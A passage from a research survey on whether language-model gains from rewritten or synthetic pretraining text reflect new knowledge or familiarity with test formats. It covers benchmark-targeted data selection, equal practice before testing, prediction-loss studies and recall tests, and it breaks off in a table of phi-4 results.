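Prompting for a new style also changes the length of the text. When Pieler and colleagues rewrote C4, its 172 billion tokens became 176 billion as questions and answers, 161 billion as encyclopedic prose and 85 billion in language for toddlers. With a fixed token budget, a model can therefore train on about twice as many pages in toddler language as in questions and answers. Niklaus and colleagues instead repeated short outputs until they had enough tokens. Models given summaries may therefore have trained on the same text several times, which could have lowered their scores.

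The style of the rewrite also affects which facts reach the student model. In the published samples about Paul Revere Williams, the generator worked from one web page. The math version says that Williams joined the American Institute of Architects in 1923, died in 1980 and created more than 2,500 buildings. The table version contains only the names of famous clients. A student model trained on the table version could not answer a question about the buildings, however well it had learned the format of the test.

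The same problem affects the poor result for Extract Knowledge. Its prompt tells the generator to drop anything without useful facts and concentrate on academic and professional subjects, so the student may have missed everyday material that the other versions kept. Extract Knowledge and Wikipedia both produce encyclopedic prose without questions, yet their averages differ by 1.3 points. That difference is nearly as large as the 1.4-point gap between Wikipedia and Diverse QA Pairs, which is supposed to measure the value of questions and answers.

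## Changing familiarity with the test format alone

Rewriting a page changes more than its layout, so two other kinds of experiment avoid rewriting. In one, researchers add or select existing web pages that resemble the tests. In the other, they give finished models all the same practice questions before testing them. If familiarity with the format explains most of the benefit of rewritten text, pages that resemble the tests should bring similar gains, and equal practice should make the gains disappear.

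### Adding conversational web text

The DatologyAI team's experiment with conversational text in *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* is of the first kind. The team used an existing classifier to find four types of page in RedPajama, a public collection of web text: audio transcripts, customer support, frequently asked questions, and question-and-answer forums. These pages made up 3.67% of the collection. The team trained models with about 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens each, and filled the rest of each training set with random RedPajama text.

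| Share of conversational text | Average accuracy, five-shot |
|---|---|
| 3.67% (unchanged) | 43.2% |
| 10% | 43.5% |
| 20% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 44.1% |

The step from 20% to 50% replaced 6 billion tokens and added only 0.1 points. Rewriting raised scores more in the team's other experiments with students of this size. A student trained on equal parts good and ordinary web text averaged 45.6%, and rewriting the ordinary half raised the average to 48.6%.

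The gains of 0.9 and 3.0 points are not strictly comparable, because the rewriting average includes zero-shot tests, whereas the conversational student models were tested only with five-shot prompts. The five solved examples in those prompts already show the format, so prior familiarity with it had less to add.

Conversational text is also a poor stand-in for the format of a test. A forum reply that opens with a greeting, or a long interview transcript, gives a model little practice at answering a question briefly and immediately. Lists of frequently asked questions come closer, but the team did not test them separately. The subjects changed too, since customer-support pages are mostly about products and the benchmarks include a lot of school science. The result is therefore evidence that not all back-and-forth text raises scores, but it provides little evidence about the short questions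 and answers that the rewriting prompts produce.

### Choosing pages that resemble the tests

A more direct approach is to pick web pages for their similarity to benchmark questions. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, did this with a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking:

1. Collect questions from the benchmarks' training sets, which are separate from the test questions. The main version used ten benchmarks and more than 14,000 questions.
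2. Take a random sample of 10 million web pages. Use an embedding model to turn every page and every question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. For each question, rank all 10 million pages by similarity. A page's score is the best rank it gets from any question.
4. Train a small classifier to tell the top tenth of these pages from the rest by their words.
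5. Run the classifier on the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring pages, up to a tenth of all tokens.

A page can score well by being close to a single question. To reach the top tenth, it had to be among roughly the 200 closest pages for at least one question. Even then, the similarity was only about 0.5, where identical texts score 1, because ordinary web pages rarely look like test items.

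Mizrahi and colleagues trained more than 500 models to estimate how much computation each data selection method needs to reach a given average score on the ten benchmarks. Their method needed 21% as much computation as unfiltered text and 55% as much as DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing filter. On Nemotron-CC, where about 30% of the tokens are rewritten text, it needed 40% as much as the DCLM filter.

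The gains did not extend to other tests. The table gives average scores for models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

| How the pages were selected | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten benchmarks | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |

The model trained on pages that matched the ten standard benchmarks led the DCLM model by 1.7 points on those tests and trailed it by 2.1 points on the rest. Someone who looked only at those ten would have concluded that its data was better. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that this can also happen by accident, because developers usually refine their data by testing versions on a few familiar benchmarks. Developers who produce rewritten text compare prompts and generators in much the same way, on many of the same tests.

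### Similar subjects or similar layout

A page can resemble a test question in its subject, its layout or both. Mizrahi and colleagues did not set out to separate the two, but some of their smaller experiments help. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens and targeted one benchmark at a time. A selection of the scores:

| Benchmark targeted | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
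|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 23.1 | 42.2 | 43.7 | 50.4 |
| MMLU | 25.3 | 15.6 | 53.0 | 47.2 | 50.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 25.7 | 11.8 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 58.4 |
| HellaSwag | 15.6 | 7.8 | 28.7 | 40.3 | 61.5 |
| All ten | 40.4 | 22.5 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 59.9 |

The model scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, while a model of the same size trained on ten times as much unfiltered text scored 43.8. TriviaQA tests recall, so the selected pages probably contained more of the facts that trivia questions cover. This is a gain in knowledge, though in a narrow range of subjects. The same model did worse on HellaSwag than the models targeted at ARC-Easy or at all ten benchmarks.

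MMLU and HellaSwag both have four choices per question, yet targeting HellaSwag left the MMLU score close to the 25% expected from guessing. Targeting ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, brought the MMLU score to 48.1%. Shared subjects evidently mattered more here than a shared number of choices. The transfer between TriviaQA and WebQuestions is less informative because both consist of short questions about well-known people, places and events.

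Mizrahi and colleagues also tried a simpler method, in which they trained a classifier to tell benchmark questions from web pages and kept the pages it rated most like the questions. The classifier was 99.5% accurate, presumably because test items look distinctive. But training on those pages gave an average score of 59.7 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 62.3 for the full method. Resemblance to test items in general was therefore a worse guide to useful pages than closeness to a particular question. This is not a clean test of format, because the classifier could use subject words as well as layout. Mizrahi and colleagues also suggest that the full method may have done better because its harder task forces the classifier to learn more useful features.

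Another experiment used text from other sources in place of the benchmark questions. Pages that resembled StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, gave an average of 56.3, and pages that resembled Wikipedia gave 55.9. Unfiltered text gave 56.0, so neither helped much. Like the DatologyAI experiment, the forum result suggests that ordinary questions and answers do little by themselves.

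Pages that resembled DM Mathematics, a set of generated school mathematics questions, gave 60.4. This is harder to explain by subject, because mathematics makes up only a small part of the ten benchmarks. The closest web pages may have been lessons and homework help, which share an instructional style with school tests, but Mizrahi and colleagues did not examine the pages.

Contamination does not explain the gains. Selecting pages by their similarity to the test questions gave 62.4, almost the same as the 62.3 from selecting them by similarity to training questions, and removing pages that overlapped with the tests changed the average by 0.2 points.

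Narrow selection helped small models most. Keeping only 3% of the tokens worked best at the smallest compute budgets, but the best share rose to about 30% with a thousand times the compute. Most experiments on rewritten text use small models, so they may overstate how much training text that closely matches the tests would help a large model.

### Giving every model the same practice

The second design starts from existing models. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) uses the phrase "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about the tests when preparing training data. Examples include adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining text and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores. This differs from contamination because neither practice requires the model to see any test questions.

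They collected 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023. Around then, developers began to report putting instructions and questions into pretraining data. To compare newer and older models fairly, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = r + α · max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The quantity of interest, θ, is the average score advantage of a newer model over an older one pretrained with the same amount of computation.

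Newer models led older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material and tested it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. After three passes through this material, the lead was close to zero on both tests because the older models had improved much more, often after starting at the level of guessing.

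To check the method, the researchers created a gap themselves. They gave extra practice to copies of the older models, which then outscored the originals by slightly more than newer models had outscored older ones. When both groups were given the full practice, the gap disappeared. Equal practice can therefore remove an advantage that is known to come from practice.

The method could miss a real lead of one or two points on MMLU, which is about the size of many of the gains from rewriting. In a related analysis, the standard error of the remaining lead was 0.9 points for MMLU and 3.2 points for GSM8K. Comparing students trained in identical ways should be more precise, because the 56 models differ in many respects besides their age.

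Practice did not close every gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the comparison on five harder benchmarks, using the same practice material. Newer models' lead almost disappeared on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles. It fell by 40% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, by 33% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and by only 19% on MMLU Pro. On the last two, the remaining lead was still statistically significant. Newer models may have known more of what these tests require, or the practice may have been a poor match, since MMLU Pro has up to ten choices per question.

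### The same questions in a different format

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also changed the question format without further training the models. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally use cloze scoring, and newer models had no significant lead over older ones on either benchmark. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered choices, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Training on other multiple-choice questions removed this lead.

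The reverse was true on MMLU, where newer models led when the choices had letters, but their lead under cloze scoring was small and not significant. The questions and model weights were the same in both versions, so most of the lead must have come from skill with lettered questions. Memorisation of the test questions is a poor explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should also have done better under cloze scoring.

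This comparison is stronger evidence against a large difference in knowledge between newer and older models than against a small one. Models score much lower on MMLU in the cloze format than when they answer with letters, and the differences between models shrink when all of them do badly.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) provides similar evidence by testing facts in several formats at different points in a single training run. The model became competent at completing sentences with the facts after 70,000 training steps, at answering open questions after 85,000, and at multiple choice after 99,000. It could not reliably judge whether a statement was true until the last stage of pretraining. A test in one format can therefore miss facts that the model can already produce in another.

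Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also suggest that models trained on "higher quality" datasets may score well largely because those datasets contain more text that resembles the test tasks. Their example is DCLM-Baseline, whose makers trained its filter to prefer pages that resemble two collections of questions or instructions with answers. A baseline can contain practice for the tests without being rewritten, which may help explain why the original DCLM text did so well on SQuAD in the experiments of Niklaus and colleagues.

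### Rankings after practice

Practice also changes how models rank. After the 56 models in the 2024 study were given equal practice, their ranks changed by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU. The largest changes were 21 and 16 places, respectively.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the idea to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six families and had at most 14 billion parameters. Some were only pretrained, and others had also been trained to follow instructions. For each benchmark, they trained each model separately on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's own training questions, then tested it zero-shot. This produced 1,464 trained versions.

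The researchers used a statistic called Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks agreed on the order of the models. It is 1 if the benchmarks put every pair of models in the same order, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they disagree on all of them. Practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs on average before practice and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

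NQ-Open, a recall test of questions people typed into a search engine, showed one of the largest changes. Before practice, its ranking of the models had little in common with the others (an average τ of 0.23). Qwen1.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, came 50th of 61, just behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million. After practice, it came 14th and the GPT-2 model 57th. Both had the same practice questions, so the larger model must already have stored far more of the facts. Format therefore affects scores on recall tests too, at least when the prompt contains no examples.

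Zhang and colleagues tested whether practice might create the agreement between rankings by making all the models alike. They measured how well each model, before any practice, predicted new text from 2025, taken from Wikipedia, StackExchange and scientific preprints. For models with no instruction training, this measurement agreed well with benchmark rankings after practice (τ of 0.78), so practice seems to reveal differences that already existed. The agreement was much weaker for instruction-trained models (τ of 0.51), because instruction training can raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

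Equal practice could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, equal practice leads to a single stable outcome in which models rank by their underlying quality. Current benchmarks have no such stable outcome, and each developer can keep gaining by adjusting to what the others do. However, the proof concerns competition between developers and assumes that models have an underlying quality to rank.

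### Practice without a training set

Many tests have no suitable practice questions, and the choice of substitute can greatly affect a model's score. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on four different sets of 1,000 examples. Its score on MATH500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the training set. A comparison of two models may still mislead if both practise on the same poor set.

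Their alternative uses reinforcement learning on the benchmark itself, in two stages. The first stage trains the model on one question with a known answer and rewards correct responses, which teaches it what kind of answer the test requires. The second stage trains it on the test questions without their answers. The model answers each question 32 times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct and rewards it.

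Training on test questions might still inflate the scores. To check, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same. The choice of example in the first stage changed the result by less than 1 point.

They then compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained mathematics model, with versions that other researchers had trained further to reason. According to the scores reported for them, the further-trained versions were on average 27 points better. After every model had gone through the two stages, the average gap had almost vanished. (The earlier scores came from different papers, so differences in prompts and settings may have contributed to the original gap.)

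DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. It had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and Wang and Heckel conclude that this kind of training can give lasting improvements in reasoning. The result is relevant to textbook-style data, which also trains a model on text written by a stronger one. But it concerns solutions to mathematics problems and a later stage of training, so it is only indirect evidence about facts learned in pretraining.

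The method also raised scores on a clinical test, in which a model reads a patient's records and names the diagnosis. Gemma-3-1B, a general model, rose from 21.9% (worse than guessing) to 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, rose from 69.4% to 86%. One solved case could not have taught these models much medicine, so most of what they needed must already have been in their weights.

The second stage can fail badly without the first. When Wang and Heckel left out the solved case, another small model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time and scored 25%. Majority voting rewards a model for giving its most common answer, so it strengthens common mistakes as readily as correct answers. It also doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where two correct answers may look quite different.

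### What it means when a gap closes

If practice closes the gap between two models, the simplest explanation is that the weaker model lacked only experience with the format. This explanation is less convincing if the practice also taught the subject matter of the test. According to Wang and Heckel, the practice questions for MMLU are largely reading comprehension. Such questions can teach a model how to choose between lettered options but contain little of the law, medicine or history that MMLU covers. The same practice also closed the gap on HellaSwag, which has different subject matter. The simplest explanation is therefore probably right for MMLU.

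It is less secure for GSM8K. Six hundred thousand problems with solutions contain about 200 million tokens, enough to teach mathematical methods as well as the layout of an answer. An older model may have caught up by learning methods that the newer one had already learned. The same problem affects some of the 24 benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used. MedMCQA, for example, consists of medical exam questions, and a model trained on 50,000 of them will learn some medicine.

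Wang and Heckel's method avoids supplying facts, but it has a related weakness on reasoning tests. The practice is reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is also how developers had trained several of the stronger models. The pretrained model may have caught up because it received a short version of the same training. In that case, the result would show that the improvement took little training, but not that it came only from familiarity with the test format.

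If the gap closes after suitable practice, that is good evidence against new facts as the explanation, but the cause could still be either format familiarity or better retrieval. In the earlier example, practice may raise k as well as f, which would close the gap even if, before practice, the stronger student really could use more of what it knew.

None of the studies covered here gave models trained on raw and rewritten versions of the same text equal practice with test questions, or tested them with a changed answer format. Pieler and colleagues came closest by training their models further on chat conversations. Abdin and colleagues mention that gaps between data mixtures shrank after phi-4's later training, but that concerns a different comparison.

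The missing experiment would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take two existing models, one trained on raw pages and one on rewrites of those pages, and train both further on reading-comprehension questions whose passages are unrelated to the test subjects. The researcher would then test both models on MMLU, using both answer-letter and cloze scoring, and on a recall test such as TriviaQA.

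Practice would also make MMLU more useful for small students. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, models began to score above guessing on MMLU at about 10²² arithmetic operations of pretraining, or at about 6 × 10²⁰ if they had first practiced on 64,000 questions. The students of Maini and colleagues, which scored close to guessing on MMLU, were trained with about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations, by the usual estimate of six times parameters times tokens. With some practice, their scores might have shown whether rewriting had taught them any of MMLU's subjects.

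## Predicting ordinary text instead of answering questions

Practice questions are one way to separate knowledge from format familiarity. Another is to measure how well a model predicts ordinary text it did not train on, such as a novel or a court opinion.

Prediction loss measures how well a model predicts text. It is the average of −ln p over all positions in the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.3. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. In this example it is 10, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower loss and lower perplexity mean better prediction.

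Novels and court opinions contain few test items, so practice with "Question:" and "Answer:" labels does little to lower a model's loss on them, but knowledge still helps. If a held-out history of bridges contains the sentence "Ada Renwick completed the bridge at Tarnsby in 1887", a model that has learned the date will give "1887" a higher probability. If training on rewritten text raised benchmark scores without lowering the loss on ordinary text, familiarity with the test format would be a likely explanation.

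### A thousand models on web text, rewrites and textbooks

Kang and colleagues, at Meta and Virginia Tech, ran a large study of this kind in 2025. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens each. The raw text was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without quality filtering. Mistral-7B used samples of it to write three kinds of training text:

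- Encyclopedic rewrites, averaging about 550 tokens.
- Question-answer rewrites of similar length, with a prompt that asked for all the information on the page.
- Textbooks. The generator read a web page, outlined a ten-chapter book, and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone.

The textbooks took their subjects from the web at large, so the choice of topics is unlikely to have favoured them. One of the published outlines, for example, is for a textbook on the Baltimore Orioles' spring training. But the generator no longer had the web page in its input when it wrote the chapters, so most of the details had to come from its weights.

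Kang and colleagues measured each student's average loss on Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on 14 parts of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. The 14 parts include books, film subtitles, patents, court opinions and medical papers, but not code or the StackExchange forums. The table compares students with 1 billion parameters.

| Training text | Loss compared with raw web text alone |
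|---|---|
| Encyclopedic or question-answer rewrites alone | No clear improvement |
| One-third or two-thirds rewrites, the rest web text | Lower, with little difference between the two shares |
| Textbooks alone | Clearly higher |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web text | Higher |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web text | Lower after about 20 billion tokens |

At large token budgets, students trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than students trained on web text alone. To see what this means, it helps to look at the formula that Kang and colleagues fitted to the losses:

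L(D) = B/D^b + E

D is the number of training tokens, and B, b and E are constants that the researchers estimated separately for each kind of training text. The first term shrinks as D grows, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. The formula, fitted only to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

The curve is nearly flat at large budgets, so a small difference in loss can produce a large speed-up. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that b is 0.3 and the first term has fallen to 0.2. Ten times as much data would halve that term, lowering the loss by only 0.1 and the perplexity by about 10%. The speed-up also depends on the budget. If the mixture has a lower E than raw web text, it will eventually reach a loss that no amount of web text could match.

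To estimate E, Kang and colleagues used a version of the formula with a further term for the number of parameters, N:

L(N, D) = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

Estimated E was lowest for a mix of one-third encyclopedic rewrites and two-thirds web text. It was highest for raw web text alone, followed by question-answer rewrites alone, although another sentence in the paper implies that those rewrites were no better than raw text. Textbooks alone had a lower estimated E than raw web text, even though they did clearly worse in the actual runs and in an extrapolation to 8 trillion tokens. The estimates are therefore fragile. They describe models of unlimited size trained on unlimited data, while the largest student model had 3 billion parameters.

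A lower E is also not direct evidence of more knowledge, because E reflects how closely the training text resembles the test text in register as well as in content. A model with unlimited size and data would reproduce the statistics of its training text exactly. Its remaining loss would come from the unpredictability of the test text, which is the same for every model, and from differences between the training and test text.

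The same reasoning may explain why mixtures did better than either ingredient alone. If two-thirds of the training documents are web pages, an ideal model gives any test document at least two-thirds of the probability that a model trained only on web pages would give it. Its total loss on the document is therefore higher by at most ln 1.5, or about 0.4, which is 0.0004 per token for a document of 1,000 tokens. On documents that resemble the rewrites, training on the mixture can lower the loss throughout. A model trained only on rewrites has no such limit on its extra loss on untidy text.

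### The best share of rewrites, and the effect of size

Kang and colleagues trained about 400 more models to find the best share of generated text in the training data. For encyclopedic rewrites, the best share was consistently about 30%. For question-answer rewrites, it fell from about 50% in the smallest runs towards 30% in the largest. For generated textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

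By contrast, Niklaus and colleagues got their highest benchmark scores with 60% or more rewritten text. They used different pages and prompts, so the two results are not directly comparable. But a model probably needs more original web text to predict many kinds of ordinary text than it does to only answer tidy test questions.

Generated text worked less well for larger student models. With 50 billion training tokens, according to the fitted curves, large models trained only on rewrites did worse than those trained on raw web text, and the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture shrank as the student grew.

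A larger generator did not help much either. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave a lower loss than those by a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter version did no better than the 8-billion one with questions and answers, and did worse with encyclopedic prose. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar limit in benchmark scores.

Kang and colleagues reported no question-answering benchmarks, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their results don't show whether the question-answer rewrites would have raised test scores, as they did for Maini and colleagues. Kang and colleagues also used unfiltered raw text. Pieler and colleagues found that rewriting added nothing to pages already chosen for quality, so the speed-up over a filtered baseline would probably be smaller.

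### Word counts as a measure of similarity

To check whether the rewrites simply looked more like the test text, Kang and colleagues measured the distance between the token frequencies in each training set and those in the test text. Raw Common Crawl was the closest to the test text but did not produce the best model. They concluded that similarity alone does not explain which mixtures work.

But counts of single tokens are a weak measure of register, because they ignore word order. "Ada Renwick built the bridge" and "Who built the bridge? Ada Renwick" contain nearly the same words, but a model trained on one pattern may predict the other badly. The counts also depend heavily on subject matter and rare words, and a broad crawl covers more subjects and more rare words than text from a single generator.

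Some of the token-level results suggest that layout explains part of the difference in loss. The tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, has a single token for a full stop followed by a blank line. This token was rare in the Common Crawl data, and the student trained on that data had a high loss whenever it appeared in the test text. A model can reduce this loss by learning where paragraphs end, without learning any facts. Kang and colleagues say that the running average of the loss stayed stable around these tokens, so the tokens probably account for only a small part of the differences.

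### Results by domain

In their 2024 study, Maini and colleagues also measured perplexity on 21 parts of the Pile. They compared a model trained on C4 and question-answer rewrites of it with models trained on C4 alone. The abstract reports an average improvement of more than 10%, while the main text reports 50%. They averaged perplexities rather than losses, so the parts that were hardest to predict strongly influenced the result.

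On arXiv papers and Hacker News discussions, the C4 student's perplexity was nearly three times that of the student with rewrites. Rewrites of general web pages are unlikely to have taught that student so much about physics. Its lead also appeared suspiciously early. After 10 billion tokens, it already had a lower average perplexity than the C4 student had after about 150 billion. It can hardly have learned more about the world from a fifteenth of the text, so most of that early lead must have come from something quick to learn, such as punctuation, line breaks or the conventions of edited prose.

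Adding rewrites worsened perplexity on C4 itself by less than 1 point. Maini and colleagues argue that this is expected, since a model trained only on C4 is trained to match exactly that kind of text. By the same reasoning, rewrites could help on the Pile by matching the parts that C4 resembles less.

Training on rewrites alone, without the original C4 text, made perplexity much worse on many parts of the Pile, including philosophy papers and old books. The average score on general question-answering tests fell only from 48.4% to 48.2%. A model can therefore become much worse at predicting ordinary text and still do almost as well on these tests.

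The best style also depended on the domain. Maini and colleagues trained small models, with 128 million parameters, on C4 mixed with rewrites in one of four styles. The styles performed similarly on average, but choosing the best one for each domain would have improved perplexity by 16%. Question-answer rewrites helped on StackExchange, for example. Encyclopedic rewriting raised the reading level of C4 from about grade 7 or 8 to grade 10, close to Wikipedia's, and they link this to better results on text of similar difficulty. Because the four versions came from the same pages, these differences are mainly effects of register.

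### Paraphrasing compared with repetition

A developer who has run out of good web text can train on the same pages again or have a generator paraphrase them. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) compared the two approaches in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on text from Dolma 3, an open training collection, and measured the loss on held-out documents from the same collection. The generator, SmolLM2 with 1.7 billion parameters, wrote up to 16 paraphrases of each document as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables. When a page did not suit mathematics, it wrote encyclopedic prose instead.

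They extended the usual formula to cover the extra tokens:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is the number of fresh tokens and D′ the number of repeated or paraphrased ones. The factor η is the value of an extra token compared with a fresh one: 1 if it is just as useful and 0 if it is useless. It falls as D′ grows, so the total benefit levels off. Qin and colleagues describe the ceiling as a multiple of the original text, R*, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

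R* = K(D/N)^ρ N^σ

K, ρ and σ are constants fitted separately for repetition and paraphrasing. Both exponents are negative, but much more so for paraphrasing (−1.52 and −1.30) than for repetition (−0.42 and −0.41).

By the formula, with 20 fresh tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, a model with 30 million parameters could gain the equivalent of about 35 times its original text from paraphrases and 14 times from repetition. A model with 600 million parameters could gain about 0.7 times from paraphrases and 4 times from repetition. Paraphrasing was significantly better below about 50 million parameters, and repetition above about 190 million. With fewer than 8 fresh tokens per parameter, the two methods showed no clear difference for the 600-million-parameter model.

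Qin and colleagues extrapolate from their fit to predict that paraphrasing becomes ineffective for models with 7 billion parameters or more. That is over ten times the size of their largest model, so the prediction needs testing. Their comparison also favours repetition in one respect, because repeated documents have exactly the same register as the test text, while tables and FAQs do not. Qin and colleagues chose these styles because they had done well on benchmarks in the work of Niklaus and colleagues.

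In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods. They had only 200 million tokens of web text, from DCLM, to train a student with 300 million parameters. After they tuned the number of repetitions and other settings, the student's loss on held-out DCLM text was 3.55. Adding 32 encyclopedic rewrites of each page lowered it to 3.41. They estimate that the student would have needed 1.48 times as much web text to reach that loss without the rewrites. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 5%.

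This is the best evidence here that rewriting does more than match the register of the test. The raw pages and the test pages came from the same source, so encyclopedic rewrites could only make the training text less like the test text, yet the loss still fell. Because there was so little text, the rewrites may have kept the student from memorising the exact wording of each page.

The generator, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, may also have added knowledge. Kim and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because a student model five times as large, and so closer to the generator in ability, gained more from the rewrites. This is consistent with the formula from Qin and colleagues, in which a model five times as large has a ceiling for paraphrasing about 40% higher when the amount of text is fixed.

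Kim and colleagues also placed all the rewrites of a page next to each other, followed by the original. This was equivalent to training on 1.64 times as much web text, up from 1.48 times. The sentences were the same, so the further gain cannot come from new facts or a different register. It is consistent with Tao and colleagues' finding that whole books work better than separate sections.

Random changes to the wording do not have the same effect. When Maini and colleagues replaced words with synonyms or deleted some at random, the resulting models predicted the Pile much worse than models trained with rewrites.

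### When loss and benchmark scores disagree

A model can score higher on benchmarks while getting worse at predicting ordinary text. In *MAGA*, Hao, Shen and Li (2025) rewrote educational web pages for many combinations of genre and reader, such as a first-aid guide for medical students or for office workers. In their main comparison, they replaced about four-fifths of the raw educational pages with rewrites. A model with 1.7 billion parameters then averaged 43.4% on benchmarks, up from 41.2%, but its loss on the raw educational pages rose. Its loss fell on Cosmopedia, a dataset of generated text.

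Some of the extra loss arises because the student had trained on only a fifth as many tokens of the raw pages. Hao and colleagues found that the extra loss appeared mainly towards the end of a document. They suggest that the student relied more on general patterns and less on memorised sequences. An unfamiliar register should raise the loss most at the start of a document, when there is little context to identify the kind of text, so register may not be the whole explanation.

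The benchmark gain is not clear evidence of knowledge either. The largest rise was on zero-shot TriviaQA, from 5.0% to 20.4%. The smallest student without rewrites scored only 0.02%, which suggests it often failed to answer in the expected form.

With textbooks, the two measures have agreed. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) describes an early experiment that trained a 237-million-parameter model on Cosmopedia mixed with human-written text. As the share of Cosmopedia grew, perplexity on the Pile rose and scores on other tasks gradually fell. This supports Kang and colleagues' poor result for textbooks alone.

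Qin and colleagues also plotted benchmark results against loss, and the students trained on paraphrases fell on the same curve as those trained on repeated text. The benchmarks included SQuAD, the reading test on which Niklaus and colleagues saw the largest gains from similar prompts. If question-style paraphrases had taught mainly the test format, these students should have scored higher than others with the same loss. However, the largest student had only 600 million parameters, half the size of those that Niklaus and colleagues trained, and models this small may not benefit much from practice with the test format.

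### How far the register objection goes

Prediction loss is also biased, because it depends on the choice of test text. Benchmarks made up of questions favour question-answer rewrites, while the encyclopedic mixture had the lowest estimated E on the Pile, which contains a lot of edited prose. The results by domain suggest that a different test text could change the order again. Kang and colleagues published only averages over all their domains, so readers cannot tell whether the encyclopedic mixture gained mainly on Wikipedia and similar text.

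The objection is weaker against the finding that rewrites can help at all. Kim and colleagues saw a benefit on text that matched the raw pages, and because their rewrites were encyclopedic, practice with test questions cannot explain it. But their student model had very little text to learn from, so the result is less informative for a developer with trillions of tokens of web pages.

Learning facts also lowers the average loss only a little, because most tokens in a document don't depend on them. Suppose one token in 50 is a name or date that the student could have learned, and learning them lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss falls by 0.04. It would fall by the same amount if the student learned to expect a paragraph break that occurs once in 100 tokens, lowering the loss there by 4.

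One remedy is to measure the loss only on the words that state the fact. Qin and colleagues did something similar for TriviaQA, where their student models were too small to answer many questions correctly. They gave each model the question and measured how well it predicted the correct answer. Models trained on paraphrases again did no better than others with the same overall loss. But this measurement still uses the test format, because the prompt is a trivia question.

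## Tests of factual recall

If a student model learns facts from generated text that it would otherwise lack, its scores on recall tests such as TriviaQA should rise along with its other scores. If only the other scores rise, new facts are unlikely to be the main cause.

A rise in recall scores is harder to interpret, because it can come from better retrieval or practice at giving short answers as well as from new knowledge. Recall tests also cover only some kinds of fact, so a model could learn a lot of chemistry from generated textbooks without scoring higher on trivia questions.

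### Training without web text

In Microsoft's work on phi-4 in December 2024, Abdin and colleagues found that generated text could be repeated many times in training and remain useful. In small training runs of equal length, models trained on 12 passes through this text scored higher on MMLU than models trained on 4 passes plus enough fresh web pages to make up the remaining tokens.

They then trained a model with 13 billion parameters on generated text alone, with more than 20 passes through each source. A second model got half its tokens from "web rewrites", which follow the original pages more closely than the rest of the generated text. The table compares both models with phi-3-medium, an earlier model with 14 billion parameters trained on web pages and generated text.

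| Benchmark | Generated text only | Half generated text, half web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |
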